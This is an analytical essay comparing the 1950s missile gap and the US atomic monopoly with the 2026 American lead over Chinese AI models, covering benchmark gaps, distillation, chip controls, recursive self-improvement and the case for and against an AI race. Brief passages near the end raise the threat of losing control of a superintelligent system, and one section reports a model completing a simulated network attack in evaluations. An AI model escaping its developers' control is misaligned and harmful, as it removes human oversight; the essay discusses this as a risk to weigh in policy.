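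In November 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Kaplan argues that there was no solid evidence for the Soviet figure, and that once the estimate of 500 bombers was no longer credible, Air Force intelligence in effect replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. That explanation may be a little too simple, since the Soviets had tested a missile and Americans had seen the result, though one test is very weak evidence of how many missiles a country will build.

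### The dispute over Soviet missile tests

By the summer of 1958 American radar had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, knew from experience that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable. He reasoned that if the Soviets were about to deploy 100 missiles, they must have carried out more than six tests, and the CIA had missed some. He told this to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force who was preparing to run for president.

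An investigation found no extra tests. Over the following months Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, and his staff came to accept the other explanation for the contradiction, that the Soviets were not about to deploy 100 missiles. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that the Soviets had carried out a total of 25 tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected by then. It concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort.

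The February 1960 NIE, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, adopted that view, but the agencies still expected at least 140 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force expected much faster growth after that. Its intelligence chief argued that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for deterring an attack.

By the next estimate, in August 1960, the agencies disagreed so widely that they gave three separate forecasts. That estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, acknowledged that nobody had positively identified any operational launch site outside the test range.

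The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. The figures for June 1961 and the final row come from a study by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint.

| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, agreed range | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 | State Department |
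| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 | State Department |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | – | 400 | CIA |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | – | 700 | CIA |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 | CIA |
| June 1961, agreed range | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 | Bird and Bird |
| June 1961, Air Force | At least 120 | 300 | 550 | Bird and Bird |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "A few" | 50–100 | 100–200 | Bird and Bird |
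| September 1961, agreed range | 10–25 (September) | – | 75–125 | Office of the Historian |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 | About 100 | About 250 | Office of the Historian |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 38 | 91 | Bird and Bird |

The February 1960 agreed forecast of Soviet missile numbers was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961, only 16 months ahead, and about four to five times too high for mid-1963. The Army and Navy came closest, but even their August 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was more than twelve times the true number. The September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was the first agreed range to include the true number.

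### The 1960 campaign

John Kennedy, then a senator, made the missile gap a main theme of his campaign for president. He, Symington, Henry Jackson and Lyndon Johnson were among the leading Democrats who supported the Air Force's case. In January 1960 Johnson led a hostile Senate hearing at which Dulles had to explain why the estimates had fallen. A week earlier the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, had told Congress that there was no gap, explaining that analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do as well as what they could do. To the senators, this sounded as if the administration had changed the measure to get a better result. Dulles replied that his analysts also had better evidence.

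Kennedy narrowly won the 1960 election, though nobody can show that the missile gap decided it. In February 1961 his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no gap, and the White House quickly disowned the remark. The intelligence agencies had not yet reached McNamara's conclusion.

### How the missile gap ended

A Soviet missile shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. Its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was on his way to photograph Plesetsk and Yur'ya, where analysts suspected the Soviets were building launch sites. The flights stopped, and for a few months the Americans could not look inside the country.

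On 18 August the United States launched the first successful mission of Corona, a satellite that took photographs and dropped the film back to earth. The mission produced more usable pictures of Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered enough ground to help with a problem the U-2 had never solved. Showing that the Soviet Union had hardly any launch sites required photographs of almost everywhere a site might be.

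In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to give the impression of a great missile force when he had practically none. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His word alone was not enough to overturn the estimates, and the National Intelligence Estimate of June 1961 still allowed for 100 ICBMs. Satellite pictures from June and July then showed new launch sites under construction. Analysts learned from them what to look for, and found that many of the places they had suspected contained no such sites.

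According to the September estimate, the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers because their first ICBM, though powerful and reliable, was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. It needed elaborate support equipment, and its very cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. In about 1958, Soviet leaders had probably decided to build only a few and wait for a better missile. The first ICBM was still an excellent space rocket, and the Soviets kept launching it. Analysts had taken the continued launches as a sign that the Soviets meant to deploy it widely.

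The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, published the gist of the new estimate four days after the agencies approved it. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, made the point officially. He told business leaders in Virginia that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. Khrushchev was then pressuring the West over Berlin, and he learned from the speech that Washington knew how weak his missile force was.

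### Why the estimates were too high

The most basic error was to infer what the Soviet Union would build from what it could build. When analysts had no direct evidence of Soviet plans, they worked out how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bombers and missile sites, then asked whether Soviet factories could make that many. The February 1960 estimate called its judgement about Soviet goals its "critical feature" and based that judgement partly on such calculations. American plans to build more missile sites could therefore raise the forecast of the Soviet force, because the Soviets would need more missiles to attack those sites. By August 1960 the agencies acknowledged that the calculations gave results too varied to rely on.

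The evidence was also much weaker for missiles than for bombers. The CIA (1961) explained in June that its bomber figures came mainly from good information about production and units, while its missile figures relied far more on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking. An analyst who already believed the Soviets wanted superiority could therefore fit almost any missile figure to the evidence.

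Worst-case assumptions had too much influence. The Air Force presented a long list of suspected launch sites, and officers at the Strategic Air Command claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. In the spring of 1960, a working group from several agencies checked about 95 locations. It confirmed only the test range and rated four others as possible. But failing to find missiles could not disprove the claim that they were well hidden. CIA analysts tried a better test, which was to look for the traces a large programme would leave. American contractors' experience suggested that 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them.

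Each service's estimate suited its budget. The Air Force, which wanted several thousand ICBMs, estimated that the Soviet force was large, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, estimated that it was small. Other officials knew the Army and Navy had this motive and discounted their figures. They also distrusted the Navy because its intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. In this case, however, his figures were closer to the truth than the Air Force's.

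RAND's strategists did not know how much the agencies disagreed. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the NIEs to contractors, so RAND received only the Air Force's figures and, sometimes, higher ones from the Strategic Air Command. The strategists tested their conclusions by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought they were being generous, unaware that some agencies expected only 50.

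Khrushchev encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted that production had begun. He seems to have hoped that an imaginary missile force would win him concessions, especially over Berlin. The bluff gained him little there, and it gave advocates of a larger American force one of their best arguments.

Secrecy kept the mistake from being corrected in Washington. Eisenhower had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the old forecasts had assumed a second factory that the Soviets never built, and this made Eisenhower confident in resisting the new alarm. When Symington told him in August 1958 that he was being misled, Eisenhower replied that the senator's sources could not know everything. He did not mention the U-2. The Soviet government already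 knew about the flights and had complained about them, so the secret was mainly kept from Congress and the American public. But admitting to the flights would have challenged Khrushchev openly and might have ended them.

The U-2 pictures probably would not have settled the argument anyway. Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and in the hope of an arms agreement. When the flights ended in 1960, they still had not covered many of the likely launch areas. Eisenhower could have shown that Americans had looked for missiles and not found them, but the Air Force already knew that and had not changed its view.

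### Whether caution was reasonable

Bird and Bird call the estimates of future Soviet strength "reasonable, although erroneous". This defence is partly persuasive. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first, it was extremely secretive, and its leader claimed to be producing missiles in quantity. American analysts had also badly underestimated it in 1949. Underestimating it again seemed far more dangerous than overestimating it, because 100 accurate missiles might have destroyed most of the bombers on which the United States relied.

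The defence is much stronger for 1957 than for 1960. In the autumn of 1957 nobody could have known that the Soviets would deploy so few of their first missiles. By August 1960 the Soviets had been testing slowly for three years, and a thorough search had not confirmed any sites. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the evidence consisted of such negative signs, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He had access to the same material as the others, so a better estimate was possible at the time, even if not the correct one.

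The defence also rests on a confusion between an estimate and a decision. A government can believe that its rival probably has ten missiles and still prepare for 100, because being wrong would be so dangerous. If analysts have already raised the number to be safe, and planners then add their own margin, the government counts the same risk twice. Some precautions also depend less on the forecast than others. Dispersing the bombers, keeping some in the air and putting missiles in submarines would have made a surprise attack less attractive whether the Soviets had ten missiles or 500. A very large force of land-based missiles was much harder to justify if the Soviet force was small.

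### Minuteman and Cuba

After Sputnik the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and they continued after the scare ended. The largest missile programme was Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM that could be kept ready to launch in an underground silo. The Strategic Air Command pressed for 10,000 of them, according to Gresham, ten times the number the country eventually built.

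A force of 1,000 was therefore a compromise, but the Soviet Union had fewer than 100 launchers in mid-1963. The missile gap is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference. Minuteman was cheaper and less vulnerable to attack than earlier missiles, the Air Force would have wanted it in any case, and the Soviet force grew quickly later in the decade. But Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the United States had too few missiles, and building only a few hundred would have been awkward for him.

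Historians disagree about whether the end of the missile gap helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1962 to send missiles to Cuba, some months after Gilpatric's speech. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but according to the September 1961 estimate it had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. Moving some of these missiles to Cuba was a quick way to threaten American cities. The Soviets planned about 40 launchers there, which would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missiles they could fire at the United States in a first salvo.

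The main alternative explanation is that Khrushchev sent the missiles to protect Cuba's communist government, which the United States had tried to overthrow with an invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961. He gave this reason himself, but he also wrote that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power, and the two motives are compatible. Khrushchev already knew about the Soviet weakness that Gilpatric described, but the speech meant that he could no longer bluff. The American build-up, which the scare had helped to justify, also gave him a larger real gap to close.

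### Belfield and Ruhl on mistaken sprints

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe the missile gap as one of two "mistaken sprints". The other is the Manhattan Project, which many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. But Hitler decided in June 1942 not to make a serious attempt at one. Belfield and Ruhl argue that in both cases able people rushed to build a weapon in a race that did not exist and brought forward the danger they feared, and that several came to regret it. They think the scientists of 1942 acted sensibly on what they knew, and do not blame them. They advise putting more effort into intelligence about rivals and being sceptical of alarming claims.

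Their account of the missile gap relies on the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, who wrote that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four ICBMs" against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate gives 10 to 25 launchers, although later analysis put the number at four in mid-1961. The error does not affect their main point, since the United States was ahead on either figure.

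Their claim that the sprint hastened the arrival of ICBMs is less well supported. The Soviet programme began soon after the Second World War and was not a response to American fears of a gap. By 1961 the Soviets were testing two new models. With better intelligence, the United States might have built fewer missiles or built them later, but both countries would still have had ICBMs in the 1960s.

Belfield and Ruhl think AI is especially prone to such scares, and they apply the warning to claims that China is ahead. Software is harder to check than most military hardware. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to copy something that may not be achievable. Khrushchev kept up a similar deception about missiles for about four years.

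## How an AI lead compares with the atomic monopoly

On most measures, the best Chinese AI models of 2026 performed about as well as the best American models of four to nine months earlier. The atomic monopoly lasted more than four years. An AI lead is also harder to measure, because people disagree about which tests count.

### How long AI leads are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index of AI capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests. The essay *How far behind are open models* compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. This comparison overlaps with comparisons between countries because most Chinese developers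 publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

| Comparison | Gap | What it leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | Seven months on average; between four and 14 | Models that companies use internally but have not released | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, April 2026 | About eight months | Unreleased models; most everyday work | CAISI |
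| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | Four months on average | Unreleased models; skills the benchmarks miss | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks | Eight to ten months on private tests, four to six on public ones | Many models that nobody ran on every test | *How far behind are open models* |
| Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, July 2026 | Four to seven months; six to ten through most of 2025 | Every skill except hacking | AISI |

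In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightened its restrictions.

Some reports make the gap look much smaller by giving it as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the difference at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Such figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, but they scored 46% and 79% on a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI's overall scale implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times DeepSeek's.

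The choice of tests also changes the gap in months. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old, while CAISI found that it matched one that was eight months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its tests, some of which were not public, before seeing the results. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which probably explains much of the difference between public and private tests in the table. However, outside companies that host open-weight models for private tests sometimes run the models badly, which would make the gap look too large.

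Even with a single index, the estimated length of the lead depends on the method. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Its score falls between those of GPT-5, which scores 150.0 and came out eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out five months earlier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 recommends fitting a smooth trend instead of picking the nearest model. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and on that trend Kimi K2.6 was about seven months behind.

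Estimates of the AI lead in cyber capabilities can quickly go out of date. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of four months earlier. In July, British and American testers tried Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on a simulated attack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An expert interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. So the newer and better Chinese model was not necessarily closer to the frontier, because the frontier had moved too.

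Comparisons based on tests leave out two things that matter more than the choice of tests. The first is that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though the figure is the writer's personal estimate.

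The second is that all these figures measure how old American models were when Chinese developers matched them. Nobody will know how long the lead of today's best models is until a rival matches them. The seven-month average since 2023 is better evidence than anyone had about the Soviet bomb in 1948, because Chinese developers have caught up repeatedly. But it would be a poor guide if the conditions that let them catch up changed.

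### How often the leading company changes

The American lead in AI is longer than any single American company's lead over its rivals. On Epoch AI's index, Google overtook OpenAI on 18 November 2025 and lost first place 23 days later. It regained first place on 19 February 2026 and lost it again after two weeks. The margins are often so small that two or three companies are effectively tied for first. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, though each score was uncertain by several points.

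### What ends a lead

The main differences from the 1940s are as follows.

| Feature | Atomic monopoly | AI lead in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What ends it | A rival's own plants and ore, with help from spies | Imitation, published research, theft and access to chips |
| Holder | The US government | A few American companies |
| Rivals | One hostile state | Dozens of Chinese companies, and the leaders themselves |
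| What use reveals | That the weapon works | What the model can do, plus material for copying it |
| Whether the advantage levels off | Yes, once both sides can retaliate | Unknown |

Distillation, a way of imitating a rival's AI model, has no close equivalent in the history of the bomb. A developer prompts the rival's model many times and uses the answers to train its own. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that, according to Anthropic, three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million of these exchanges. ChinaTalk reports a later campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges.

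ChinaTalk also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation shortens the American lead by about six and a half months. Without distillation, past trends suggest the lead would be about 13 months, because the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The estimate rests on scarce evidence but fits the measured gap fairly well. On these figures, each doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds only about three months to the lead before distillation is counted, so even a large change in the number of chips may change the lead by less than people expect.

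American developers have begun to hide their models' detailed reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers still offer access to its models in China. Customers who use a model to write software also need to see the code and many of the steps the model takes, and a rival can train on those.

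Published research and gossip spread ideas even when nobody copies a model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several other companies built their own. Seeing that something works encourages others to put more effort into it, much as the bombing of Hiroshima encouraged Soviet physicists.

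Theft could end an AI lead faster than it ended the atomic one. Soviet spies stole only a design, but a rival that copied a model's weights would have a finished product it could run on suitable computers. But the rival would lack the people and methods to build the next model, so a single theft might let it match the leader for only a few months.

Chips are the closest parallel to uranium. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares four earlier technologies and finds that governments control physical assets far more easily than ideas or software. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that China is held back mainly by a shortage of advanced chips and memory, and that its plentiful electricity and trained engineers cannot make up for it. Like Groves's uranium purchases, American restrictions on chip sales to China have slowed the rival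 without stopping it. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. The 1940s give some reason for caution, since American analysts then mistook a shortage of good ore for a limit on what the Soviet Union could build.

### Who holds the lead, and what its use reveals

In 1946 Truman could offer to give up atomic bombs because his government owned all of them. No American AI company can make such an offer for its competitors, and the government would have to regulate or persuade the companies before it could promise anything on their behalf. The number of rivals also makes the lead harder to preserve. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens in China. If one Chinese company fails or loses its supply of chips, another can take its place.

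Selling access to an AI model reveals more to rivals than using a bomb did. Soviet scientists could not learn from Hiroshima how to make plutonium, but a company that sells access to its best model lets rivals test it and collect its answers. If the company keeps the model to itself, it reveals much less, but it loses revenue and other governments have to guess what it has.

Guessing at a rival's AI capabilities could be dangerous. Karl Mueller argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly feared a disarming attack might strike first. The mistaken belief in a missile gap lasted four years, even though missiles need launch sites that satellites can photograph. Satellites can also photograph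 data centres, but the images do not show how capable the models inside are.

### Whether the advantage levels off

Once two countries can each destroy the other's cities even after being attacked, more bombs add little security. Nobody has found a similar point for AI. Better models might keep producing better software, science and weapons, and each improvement might be worth having even if a rival's model was already very good.

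Nuclear weapons may limit what an AI lead can achieve. In a paper in the same collection, James Fearon, a theorist of the commitment problem, doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could not test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect important systems from networks. If he is right, a country with a large AI lead could become much richer and stronger in conventional forces but still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

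His argument is persuasive for an AI lead of a few months, because the leader might not have time to prepare and carry out such an attack. It is weaker for a lead that keeps growing.

### Whether AI research could widen a small lead

The best reason to doubt the comparison with the bomb is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Atomic bombs did not help anyone design better ones. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead could become a large one.

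Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its models become good enough to triple the speed of its research. In the next six months it makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 18. When the rival reaches the same point and triples its own speed, it is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has tripled.

The lead in time also grows if the rival speeds up less than the leader, perhaps because it has fewer chips for experiments. Suppose its research becomes only one and a half times as fast. The rival would then need two years to match what the leader achieves in its first year of faster research, and it starts six months late, so by the end of that first year the lead has grown from six months to 18.

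Imitation could prevent this, because a rival that trains on the answers of the leader's models might speed up its own research sooner and then have improved models of its own. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) worries about this, and notes that the Chinese company MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. Research might also speed up less than in the example, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power, and faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

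American developers have made similar claims. Anthropic writes that developers increasingly use AI to help train new models and that AI capabilities are entering "a period of great acceleration". It thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. This forecast depends on the United States closing loopholes in its chip controls and stopping distillation, so Anthropic is not predicting that self-improvement alone would widen the lead. Anthropic recommends these restrictions and would benefit from them.

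So far, public measurements do not show a self-sustaining process in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, whereas such a process should make it accelerate. The American lead over China has not clearly grown beyond its usual range either. This evidence is limited because the index covers few unreleased models, so an acceleration inside a company would show up months late, and because a steady rise in points does not necessarily mean a steady rise in useful ability. AI already helps with AI research, but it does not yet seem to help enough to make a lead grow by itself.

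### A lead in quantity

A country can match its rival's best model but still run far fewer copies. If the two models need the same computing power per copy, a country with a sixteenth of the chips can run only a sixteenth as many copies. This matters for work that a developer can divide among thousands of copies, such as writing software, searching a country's networks for weaknesses or doing AI research.

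America's lead in computing power could last much longer than its lead in model quality, just as its lead in bomb production lasted several years beyond the first Soviet test. If China's computing power doubled each year relative to America's, China would still need four years to close a sixteenfold gap. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates a smaller, fivefold American advantage but predicts that it will stay about the same size. It reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025, and estimates that sanctions raise Chinese companies' cost of computing power by about 60%.

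Efficient models reduce this advantage somewhat. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, although prices are only a rough guide to how many chips it takes to run a model. Publishing a model's weights does little to offset the American advantage in quantity, because American companies can download the same model and run more copies.

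Quantity also matters less for some of the most serious dangers. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a company network that had no active defenders. A criminal who wants to break into one poorly protected company does not need thousands of copies of the model, so a large American lead in chips would do little to protect that company.

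## The argument that a brief AI lead justifies racing

The best American AI models are only months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and some people conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can. Their argument has four premises:

1. The rival will build the technology whatever the leader does.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a very large advantage.
3. The leader can use that advantage before the rival catches up.
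4. Racing does not itself create a danger as bad as coming second.

If all four are true, a leader that slows down gives up a great deal and gets nothing in return. The argument also assumes that the world would be better off with this leader ahead than with its rival ahead. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that people who favour racing usually leave such assumptions unstated.

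### Who makes the argument

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. He thought China could compete by stealing American research and building data centres faster than the United States.

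Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy" the same year. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would then use military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until its adversaries found it better to accept the bargain than to compete.

The US government describes AI development as a race. Its July 2025 action plan, titled "Winning the AI Race", includes more than 90 federal actions, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025). On its *AI Action Plan* page, the White House writes that the country is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan's introduction, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), predicts that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain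 broad economic and military benefits.

This claim is weaker than Aschenbrenner's, because a country could have the largest AI industry without trying to be first to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman make the same distinction in *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024). They wrote that most American politicians wanted to keep a general technological advantage over China, and that this did not require a race to superintelligence.

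### Winning, avoiding second place, and gaining time

Some advocates of racing want to win outright. Aschenbrenner compares the possible result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference in losses to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give about the same advantage.

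Others mainly fear what China would do with a lead, so they do not need a plan for using an American one. Katzke and Futerman show how this fear could lead a cautious government to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build the system, because 10% is less than 20%.

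The third aim is to gain time for safety. Aschenbrenner wants a lead large enough that the United States can "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing for six months at a time when AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. He thinks a two-year lead would allow this but a two-month lead would leave no margin. The average American lead since 2023 has been seven months, so a six-month pause would use nearly all of it.

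Racing is also a doubtful way to gain time for safety. A developer that skips a month of safety work to get ahead, then uses its lead to do that work later, gains only if the later month is more useful. It might be, because researchers could then study the dangerous system itself. Developers can also lengthen a lead with little loss of safety, for example by stopping spies from stealing research, which is a large part of what Aschenbrenner recommends.

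### Whether the rival will build it anyway

The best historical evidence for the first premise, that a rival will keep building even if the leader holds back, is that Stalin's crash programme to build an atomic bomb continued throughout the talks on international control. American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb either.

A leader's rival is not always racing, as the German bomb programme and the missile gap showed. Americans hurried in both cases, as they did over the hydrogen bomb, so their belief that they were in a race was poor evidence that the rival was racing. Stalin's programme became urgent only after Hiroshima, so American actions may have made the Soviets try harder.

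*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar objection about AI, arguing that Aschenbrenner's description of a national security race makes such a race more likely. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Chinese government seemed mostly interested in particular applications of AI, and saw no clear sign that it was seeking world domination through superintelligence. That assessment is well over a year old, and Chinese companies have kept improving their general-purpose models since. Their progress does not show what the government would do if the United States held back.

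Katzke and Futerman's example depends heavily on its first premise, that all the bad outcomes are equally bad. Under that premise, the United States should race whenever China is more likely to build superintelligence than the American project is to end in disaster. Holding back would be the better choice if China's chance of building it were 5% instead of 20%, but if it were 80%, the United States should race even with a 50% chance of disaster.

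### What being first is worth

The atomic monopoly gives some support to the second premise, since it probably made Stalin more careful and helped the United States take on the defence of western Europe. But it did not produce lasting superiority.

People who favour racing can reply that superintelligence would be more than a single weapon, since it could design all the later ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts that this could happen and distinguishes two levels of advantage. At the lower level, a country could subdue its adversaries with cyberweapons or drones but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. At the higher level, which the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", it could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher. The first version of the racing argument depends on reaching the higher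 level, so James Fearon's doubts about disarming a well-prepared nuclear power apply directly to it.

The third premise, that the leader can use its advantage before losing it, has the least support from the 1940s. The United States had too few bombs, overestimated its remaining lead and was unwilling to start a war.

An AI leader might avoid the first of these problems, since it can copy software onto chips it already owns. Hacking tools could be ready almost immediately, but drones and missile interceptors would still need factories. The leader could easily misjudge its remaining time, as the CIA did.

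Mateusz thinks the United States would also remain unwilling to attack. He notes that it did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and argues that if it would not use an AI lead against China either, there is no point in racing for one. He adds that American superiority did not let it impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

Aschenbrenner's answer is that his plan does not require an attack. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

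Byrnes got nothing from a similar approach in London in 1945, because Molotov could wait while the Soviet Union built its own bomb. Waiting would be a worse strategy for China if the American lead kept growing, but about as good as it was for the Soviet Union if China was still only seven months behind. China would also have the most to gain from an attack when an American victory became clear. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger and hopes the offer would prevent a last attempt at sabotage.

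### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman use the second premise to argue against the fourth. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, then argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, even for the winner. The essay in AI Frontiers is a shorter version of their argument.

The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war. If an American project could make China's nuclear weapons useless, Chinese leaders might attack data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. They could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the United States would not respond with nuclear ones. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who were behind regularly started a direct military conflict.

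They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have little reason to race either.
- The United States might keep the project secret, but its data centres, electricity use and researchers would be hard to hide.
- China might think it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

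Good security does not solve the problem, because if China can't keep up by stealing the research, it has more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also threaten the country that built it. It would bring a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for other countries' systems to keep up, which would leave little time to test ways of controlling it.

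The third danger is the concentration of power. The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over China, and they could use it to end the democracy that Americans started the project to protect.

The argument about war is the least certain of the three. Governments have often let a rival acquire a weapon they feared. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not. Chinese leaders would also have to attack before they knew whether the American project would work. If they gave it a one-in-ten chance of success, an attack that risked nuclear war would make little sense. Katzke and Futerman's argument is stronger the more certain Chinese leaders are that the project will succeed.

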